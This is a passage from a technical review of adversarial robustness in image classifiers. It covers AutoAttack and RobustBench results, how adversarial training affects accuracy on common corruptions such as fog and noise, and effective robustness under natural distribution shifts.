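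AutoAttack became a standard largely because it worked on many models without adjustment. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 models. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

Some researchers now shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as ineffective on the models it tested and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point above the official ones, so a small gain over published results in a shortened test is weak evidence of greater robustness.

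### RobustBench and the leading accuracies in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the designs that Athalye and colleagues broke. They might also exclude a good defence, but Croce and colleagues considered reliable testing more important than accepting every kind of model.

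Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, so the maintainers can run the test themselves. The leaderboard shows a warning if Square Attack lowers a model's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues chose this rule after testing a model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.4% after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

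RobustBench's software page listed these leaders in May 2026:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

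The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so those two results aren't comparable. The second-placed ImageNet model scored 59.56%, which is six images behind the first-placed model on a test of 5,000.

The CIFAR-10 leader in the first row, from Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million synthetic training images. RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, 53.08% for TRADES and 0% for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget, none newer than 2024, so either progress on this leaderboard has slowed or developers have stopped submitting to it. The ImageNet table may also be missing the strongest model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims 71.0% l-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack for a model the table doesn't list.

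RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted test has found, which can differ from the AutoAttack result. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained network that blocks small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to set four records. The maintainers list lower accuracies for all four, which on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity came from Auto-PGD with BPDA:

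| Test | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every case, the apparent gain became a small loss. Another CIFAR-10 defence, which adds a neural differential equation to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Examples transferred from the original network lowered this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. Both defences seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, and only the last two steps of the test procedure showed that they did not.

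### What a sound result covers

Even a perfect test would apply to only one norm. A network that withstands l-infinity attacks may still fail against sparse ones.

The test would also apply to only one budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 at several values of epsilon:

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
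|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.5% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 40.2% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 8/255, "free" training looks like a cheaper method with somewhat lower accuracy. At 16/255, it gives no protection at all.

Finally, the measured robust accuracy is an average over test images from the same source as the training images. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes, and that l-infinity models did particularly badly on deer. Robust accuracy may be different in an application with different images or a different mix of classes, which is why a later benchmark, OODRobustBench, repeats the attacks on shifted data.

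## Does the training help against common corruptions?

Adversarial training can make a classifier much more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but usually makes it less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on the dataset, the network and the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, training with a very small budget raised average accuracy on corrupted images by about eight points. On ImageNet, two networks trained to withstand attack were about ten points less accurate on corrupted images than ordinary networks.

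### The two benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich built CIFAR-10-C in the same way as ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (like the grain in a dark photograph) and impulse noise (scattered pixels at extreme values)
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

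Developers should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmarks measure accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

The simplest score is the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Another is the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the network's error rate on each corruption by a baseline network's and then averages the ratios. The same training can improve one score and worsen the other, so whether a paper reports that it helps or hurts can depend on the score. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened mCE from 100 to 108. The error rate fell by 23 points on glass blur, from 43% to 20%, and rose by only 8 points on brightness, from 5% to 13%. But the brightness error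 was 2.6 times the baseline's, an increase that outweighs the glass-blur gain in the mCE. All the figures below are accuracies.

ImageNet-C results also depend on whether the test uses the released image files. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the corrupted images as JPEGs, and the extra compression makes them harder to classify. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3 network trained on noisy images. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves but 10% on the released files.

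### How a small budget could help against a large change

Corruptions change images much more than an attacker is allowed to. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average l2 size of each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The averages ranged from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening. Their training worked best with an l2 budget of 0.1.

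Ford and colleagues explain why training at such a small budget might still help against noise. For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the decision boundary and the error rate on noisy copies of that image determine each other:

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each feature, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further from the original, at 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, but almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. Only the movement directly towards or away from the boundary affects whether the copy crosses it, and the standard deviation of that movement is 0.1 however many features the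 image has.

If training doubles the distance to the boundary, from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate at the same noise level falls from 1% to about 2 in a million. A small gain in distance in the worst direction can therefore greatly reduce errors under random noise.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified point. For their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training increased both this noise level and the distance to the nearest error.

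The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't assume linearity, implies that the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate). A classifier with wide margins around noisy images must therefore make few mistakes on them. However, adversarial training widens the margins around clean images, which the theorem does not cover.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception to the pattern. It withstands small attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which makes it highly nonlinear.

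Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on noisy images as an easy check, because several defences that Athalye and colleagues had already broken did not improve accuracy in noise either. But the MNIST network would fail this check even though its robustness is real, so a poor result suggests gradient masking but does not prove it.

None of this reasoning applies directly to fog, blur or compression, which change images in structured ways.

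### Gains on CIFAR-10, losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and found a gain of nearly five points on corrupted images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C with two adversarially trained networks that other teams had built. The table gives average accuracy over the five severities:

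| Network | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2% | 27.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1% | 19.1% | 30.8% | 53.4% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
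| ImageNet ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0% | 34.3% | 32.8% | 50.5% | 49.1% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0% | 34.4% | 31.7% | 54.1% | 4.6% | 9.3% |

Every adversarially trained network did worse on fog and contrast. On CIFAR-10, the gap widened with severity. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 86.8% in the lightest fog and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the densest. On ImageNet, fog and contrast, two of the 15 corruptions, account for about half of the overall loss.

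Lower clean accuracy explains much of the remaining difference. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 15 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images and 10 points less accurate on corrupted ones, so adversarial training can reduce the damage from corruption and still leave a network less accurate on corrupted images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also had lower clean accuracy, at 87% compared with about 96%, but corruption lowered its accuracy by only 6 points on average, compared with 19 for the ordinary network, which left it more accurate on corrupted images.

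### The effect of the budget

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had tested adversarially trained networks on corruptions without adjusting the perturbation budget. They instead trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets. An ordinary network was 74.6% accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Training at an l-infinity budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. Training at 1/255 reduced clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

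At such small budgets, they could craft the examples with a single gradient step. They used 10-step PGD at 8/255 to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

The best budget also depends on the corruption. These are their CIFAR-10-C accuracies for training at different l2 budgets:

| Corruption | No attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
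| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls with every increase in the budget, even the smallest. With a well-chosen budget, these losses are small enough that the gains on noise and blur outweigh them.

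A developer therefore can't expect one network to be the best at handling both attacks and common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues note that robustness to attack doesn't extend far beyond the perturbation size used in training, so a network trained at 1/255 would be a poor defence against an attacker who can use 8/255.

Kireev and colleagues chose the budget by its score on the test corruptions, which could have exaggerated the gains. When they chose again using four extra corruptions that come with the benchmarks, such as speckle noise and saturation, they arrived at the same CIFAR-10 budgets.

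The budget explains only part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. At the same budget of 8/255, Ford and colleagues saw a gain, while Kireev and colleagues saw a small loss. Ford and colleagues used a larger network and different training settings, so these must matter too.

The gains also nearly vanish on larger images. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues again looked for the best budget:

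| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| l-infinity adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| l2 adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The l-infinity gain of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance, because results varied by about that much when the researchers repeated a related method three times on CIFAR-10. The l2 gain came from the more severe corruptions. At the highest severity, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.9%, while at the lowest it fell from 70.9% to 70.1%.

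A careful choice of budget can thus avoid the large losses that Rusak and colleagues measured, but it brings little benefit on ImageNet photographs. The four studies date from 2019 to 2021 and used convolutional networks, so the best budget for a current vision transformer may be different. They trained on dense changes like those of I-FGSM. None trained on JSMA examples, which are more similar to impulse noise because both involve large changes to scattered pixels.

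### Why fog and contrast get worse

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Random noise has a much larger share of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones.

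One hypothesis is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns (low frequencies). The network then copes better with corruptions that damage fine detail and worse with those that damage broad patterns. Training on Gaussian noise has the same effect.

To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same l2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more accurate at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the lowest. When they added noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

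They also trained a network without adversarial examples, using a filter to remove high frequencies from its input. The filter raised accuracy from 57% to 88% on glass blur but lowered it from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. Ignoring fine detail is therefore enough to produce this mix of gains and losses.

However, frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. In the densest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images hold most of their information at low frequencies.

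Another possible reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, though Yin and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a network recognises an object by an edge where one side is 0.2 brighter than the other. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce that difference by up to 0.063 by darkening the bright side and lightening the dark side, so the edge is still a reliable clue. Adversarial training teaches the network to disregard differences smaller than 0.063, because an attacker could erase or reverse them. If fog then reduces contrast to a fifth, the difference at this edge falls to 0.04, and the network may disregard it too. This would fit the steady decline on fog and contrast as the budget grows, and would also explain why training on fog-like noise made things worse.

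### Training on random noise instead

Adding Gaussian noise to training images takes no gradient calculations, so it is the obvious baseline for adversarial training. How well it works depends heavily on how it is applied. Kireev and colleagues reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by adding noise to every training image, but 85.0% by adding it to only half of each batch.

Their explanation is that noise of a fixed strength puts nearly all noisy images at about the same distance from their originals. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that distance is about 2.8 on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on such images learns to handle that one distance, and its loss was higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Keeping half the training images clean largely fixes this. Adversarial training did not have this problem in their tests.

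At 85.0%, noise on half the batch appears to beat l2 adversarial training, which scored 83.4%. But Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, and the other two kinds of noise are similar. Averaging Kireev and colleagues' figures within each group of corruptions gives a fairer picture:

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% | 79.2% |
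| Gaussian noise, every image | 84.6% | 75.7% | 83.9% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian noise, half of each batch | 89.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| l2 adversarial, budget 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 82.6% |

Outside the noise group, the last two methods have nearly equal accuracy. Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training improved accuracy in all four groups, but by these figures it slightly lowered accuracy in the weather group, because accuracy fell on fog.

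On ImageNet photographs, training with noise gives much higher accuracy on corrupted images than adversarial training does. In Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, a model trained with noise on half of each batch reached 55.2% on corrupted images, compared with 48.4% for l2 adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Rusak and colleagues further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on half of each batch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. With the noise corruptions excluded, accuracy on ImageNet-C still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on fog fell only from 46% to 44%, and accuracy on contrast corruptions stayed at 39%.

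Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network to generate adversarial noise, the random noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier learned to withstand it. Unlike I-FGSM, this network could not tailor its changes to the content of each image. The classifier trained against noise correlated within small patches scored 50.4% on ImageNet-C. With the noise corruptions excluded, it scored 47.0%, no better than a classifier trained with plain Gaussian noise.

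Training on Gaussian noise protects against attacks much less than adversarial training does. Under attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of 8/255, a ResNet-50 had 18.1% accuracy after ordinary training, 28.1% after Gaussian noise training and 58.5% after adversarial training.

### AdvProp and other combinations

AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on clean and corrupted images rather than to stop attacks. It trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind because their activations have different averages. The two kinds share all other weights. After training, the network uses only the batch normalisation layers for clean images.

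Kireev and colleagues compared AdvProp on CIFAR-10 with ordinary and adversarial training:

| Test images | Ordinary | AdvProp | l2 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Elastic stretching | 84.4% | 87.9% | 86.9% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 68.6% | 63.5% |

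AdvProp keeps nearly all of the ordinary network's clean accuracy and does much better than l2 adversarial training on fog, but it gains less on noise. It is slightly ahead of l2 adversarial training at the mildest severity (91.5% versus 91.1%) and behind at the highest (69.5% versus 71.8%). AdvProp's 15 individual accuracies average 83.2% rather than the reported 82.9%, so at least one of them may be wrong, possibly the fog figure.

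Kireev and colleagues doubt that the separate layers are necessary. Plain l-infinity training on adversarial images alone scored 82.7% on corruptions, only 0.2 points below AdvProp, which can take up to 50% longer to train with the same number of adversarial examples. Without separate layers, batches with 25% or 50% adversarial images did worse than batches with 100%. The objection is fair if only average corruption accuracy matters, but AdvProp's clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher than plain l-infinity training's, and Kireev and colleagues did not test AdvProp on ImageNet-100.

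A developer who cares only about corruptions can do better by training on varied image edits than on adversarial examples. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of transformations to the training images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits, which overlap with the test corruptions, and a network trained with the remaining edits still averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with 95% on both fog and contrast. Their adversarially trained network averaged 81%.

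Adversarial training can add a little to data augmentation methods. In Kireev and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of each image, scored 86.6%, and adding l2 adversarial training raised this to 88.3%. A stronger version of AugMix, which also penalises inconsistent predictions across the copies, rose from 88.6% to 89.0%. Kireev and colleagues' own method, which also perturbs the network's internal signals, brought the stronger version to 89.6%. On ImageNet-100, the same combination raised accuracy on corrupted images from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.4% to 87.1%.

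## Does the training help on natural distribution shifts?

Adversarial training usually makes an ImageNet classifier less accurate on newly collected photographs, mainly because it lowers accuracy on clean photographs. It has done better on paintings and sketches and on field recordings of birds. Researchers need to separate the effect of the shift from the model's ordinary accuracy to judge such results.

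### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues give the example of two models. The first is 80% accurate on the standard test set and 75% accurate on shifted data. The second model's accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses 5.

Simply comparing the two drops would not be fair either, because the expected drop depends on where a model starts. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, now called ImageNetV2, cost ResNet-152 about 11 points from a starting accuracy of 78.3%. For an ordinary model that starts at 88.3%, the expected loss is only 8.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy:

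effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test set. The function β gives the typical accuracy on the shifted set for ordinary models with the same standard accuracy as f.

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% get 81%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 81 = −5 points.

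Now suppose that a developer produced the first model by applying adversarial training to the second. The effective robustness rose by 12 points, but the new model is less accurate on both test sets. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure:

relative robustness = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model with the intervention and f is the same model without it. In this case it is 75 − 76 = −1 point.

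Relative robustness alone is not enough. If a developer replaces an ordinary 80% model with an ordinary 90% model, accuracy on the shifted data rises from 68% to 81%. That gain is useful, but any other way of raising standard accuracy to 90% would have produced it too. A useful intervention that specifically helps with the shift should score above zero on both measures.

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line through the ordinary models. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger gain than going from 50% to 60%. The line fits ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so even a small deviation from it can be meaningful there. It fits some other shifts less well.

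### The 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues estimated β from the 78 ordinary models among their 204. Most of the others either used an intervention meant to improve robustness or were trained on far more data. All 204 are convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current vision transformers or for models pretrained on images with captions.

The adversarially trained networks were trained against dense changes, bounded in l-infinity or l2 norm. Neither they nor the networks in the two later studies discussed below were trained on JSMA examples, so these studies can't show how training against changes to a few features affects accuracy on unedited data.

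The seven natural shifts fall into three groups:

- **New sources of images.** These are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes), and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
- **Neighbouring video frames.** The images come from the same two collections, but the classifier has to label every frame in a short stretch of video correctly.
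- **Photographs chosen for difficulty.** ImageNet-A contains photographs from several websites that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but nobody edited the photographs.

People had checked the labels in all these sets. In a separate experiment, people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a good enough classifier should be too.

### New photographs

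On ImageNetV2, adversarially trained networks lie close to the line for ordinary models. The table gives figures for some of them. The last column is the average accuracy under four weak PGD attacks, with budgets of at most 2/255 under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2:

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | Accuracy under weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
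| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | −0.77 | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.53 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.35 | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | "Free" adversarial | 60.5% | −0.03 | 57% |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 78.3% | +0.27 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 62.3% | +0.58 | 38% |

The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 has the highest effective robustness in the table, but it would be a poor choice for classifying new photographs. It gets fewer than half of the original ImageNet photographs right, and its 1.35-point advantage over equally inaccurate models does little to make up for that. Its relative robustness must be strongly negative, as must that of the other adversarially trained networks in the table, which lost about 14 to 16 points of ordinary accuracy and gained at most 1.3 points of effective robustness.

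Training on other synthetic changes did no better on natural distribution shifts. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which makes new training images by distorting an image-to-image network, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, was −0.08.

AdvProp, which trains on adversarial examples without giving up clean accuracy, gives a more favourable picture. Taori and colleagues' list of models includes a family of networks called EfficientNets, trained with AutoAugment alone or with AutoAugment and AdvProp:

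| EfficientNet | ImageNet accuracy, without AdvProp | With AdvProp | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, without AdvProp | With AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 78.72% | 78.54% | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| B2 | 79.78% | 79.74% | +0.17 | −0.25 |
| B3 | 81.05% | 81.09% | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| B4 | 82.55% | 82.69% | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| B5 | 83.63% | 84.30% | +0.25 | +0.51 |
| B6 | 84.13% | 84.76% | +0.14 | +0.75 |
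| B7 | 84.33% | 85.09% | +0.32 | +0.66 |

In B3 and larger networks, AdvProp raised both clean accuracy and effective robustness, so its relative robustness was positive. For B6, these figures imply a gain of a little over one point on ImageNetV2. Differences this small could partly be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that training on adversarial examples doesn't have to reduce accuracy on new photographs if the network is large and keeps its clean accuracy.

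Standard accuracy again predicted accuracy on ObjectNet well. Models that were more robust to PGD attacks tended to have slightly lower effective robustness there.

ImageNet-A is less informative because of how its creators chose the photographs. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to random guessing (0.5%, with 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above that threshold, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The adversarially trained networks in the first table are all well below the threshold, so a poor ImageNet-A score would mostly reflect their low ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above the threshold and found that robustness interventions had little effect.

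### Neighbouring video frames

One might expect adversarial training to help most on the video tests, because they are scored like robust accuracy. Each test has an anchor frame and up to 20 nearby frames that people judged to look similar, and a classifier gets credit only if it labels all of them correctly. The changes between frames come from a moving camera or subject rather than an attacker.

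Adversarially trained models did have substantial effective robustness on these tests, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. They were more likely to keep the right label on nearby frames than other models with the same accuracy on the anchor frames.

But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the anchor frames themselves, and this loss was often larger. For ResNet-50 models, Taori and colleagues report both measures:

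| Test | Average effective robustness (points) | Average relative robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +4.3 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +3.9 | −0.7 |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one would make the labels more consistent but lower accuracy by 8.5 points on average, even when only the worst frame counts. On YTBB-Robust, the average loss is small enough to be due to chance, and some adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one.

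Simpler training sometimes worked better than adversarial training on the same videos. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an effective robustness of 6.4 points, but most adversarially trained networks had no positive relative robustness. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3. Training with Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. These gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts. YTBB-Robust is also the noisiest of the tests, partly because its categories don't match ImageNet's well.

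Taori and colleagues also calculated how closely robustness to synthetic changes goes along with robustness to each natural shift. The table gives correlations between the two kinds of effective robustness, leaving out the ordinary models. A value of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to PGD |
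|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Robustness to PGD predicts effective robustness well only for neighbouring frames, the test that most resembles an attack. Even on that test, an adversarially trained model can have effective robustness and still be less accurate than the model it replaced.

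Training for one kind of robustness also may not produce another, even when the two are highly correlated. Robustness to the brightness corruption, measured on the released ImageNet-C files, correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at 0.56. But when Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with altered brightness, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.28 points.

### Paintings, sculptures and sketches

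The clearest benefit for ImageNet classifiers was on ImageNet-R, a dataset outside the main seven that contains pictures of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A network trained with PGD, and given extra layers that smooth out noise in its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it was more accurate on renditions than the same kind of network without these changes, despite the usual loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Results were similar on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings.

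Other forms of adversarial training may not help with renditions. Across all the models with some intervention or extra data, the correlation between robustness to PGD and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.30. Some of the gain may also come from the smoothing layers. Taori and colleagues mention both these layers and adversarial training as possible explanations.

An AdvProp network was the most accurate on ImageNet-R among models without extra training data, at 57.8%. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points, much lower than the PGD-trained network's, but its ordinary accuracy was much higher. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. So the best method depends on whether the developer cares about total accuracy on renditions or about the gain beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

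### Larger and more varied training data

Training on much more data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small:

| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x32d) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
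| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

For EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study, the extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5. On ImageNet-R, the gain from extra data reached 29.1 points for one model, but the extra images may have included paintings and drawings, in which case renditions would not have been a new kind of image for the network.

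The last two rows of the table show that the number of images doesn't determine the result. Both networks used the same image collection, but the EfficientNet also used self-training, in which one network labels images for another to learn from. The networks also differ in size and design, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the gap in results.

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of training data by removing images from ImageNet. They trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the dataset, and separately on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. The smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more images of the same kind seem to move a model along the line for ordinary models, not above it. Taori and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more, but these experiments could not test that because they only removed data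 from a single source. They also could not show whether the benefit begins only with datasets larger than ImageNet.

### Does protection against attack survive the shift?

So far the question has been whether a classifier correctly labels unaltered images from a new source. A developer who expects attackers also needs to know whether the classifier can withstand attacks on those images. Testing this means running an attack on each shifted image.

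In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on 706 models trained to be robust to attack. "OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution" and describes data that differ from the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used four natural variants of the test set, including two attempts to recreate it and a set of renditions. For ImageNet, they used ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. They also attacked images altered by each of the 15 common corruptions, at all five levels of severity.

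Their overall score for shifted data gives natural shifts and corruptions equal weight:

R = (average over corruptions + average over natural shifts) / 2.

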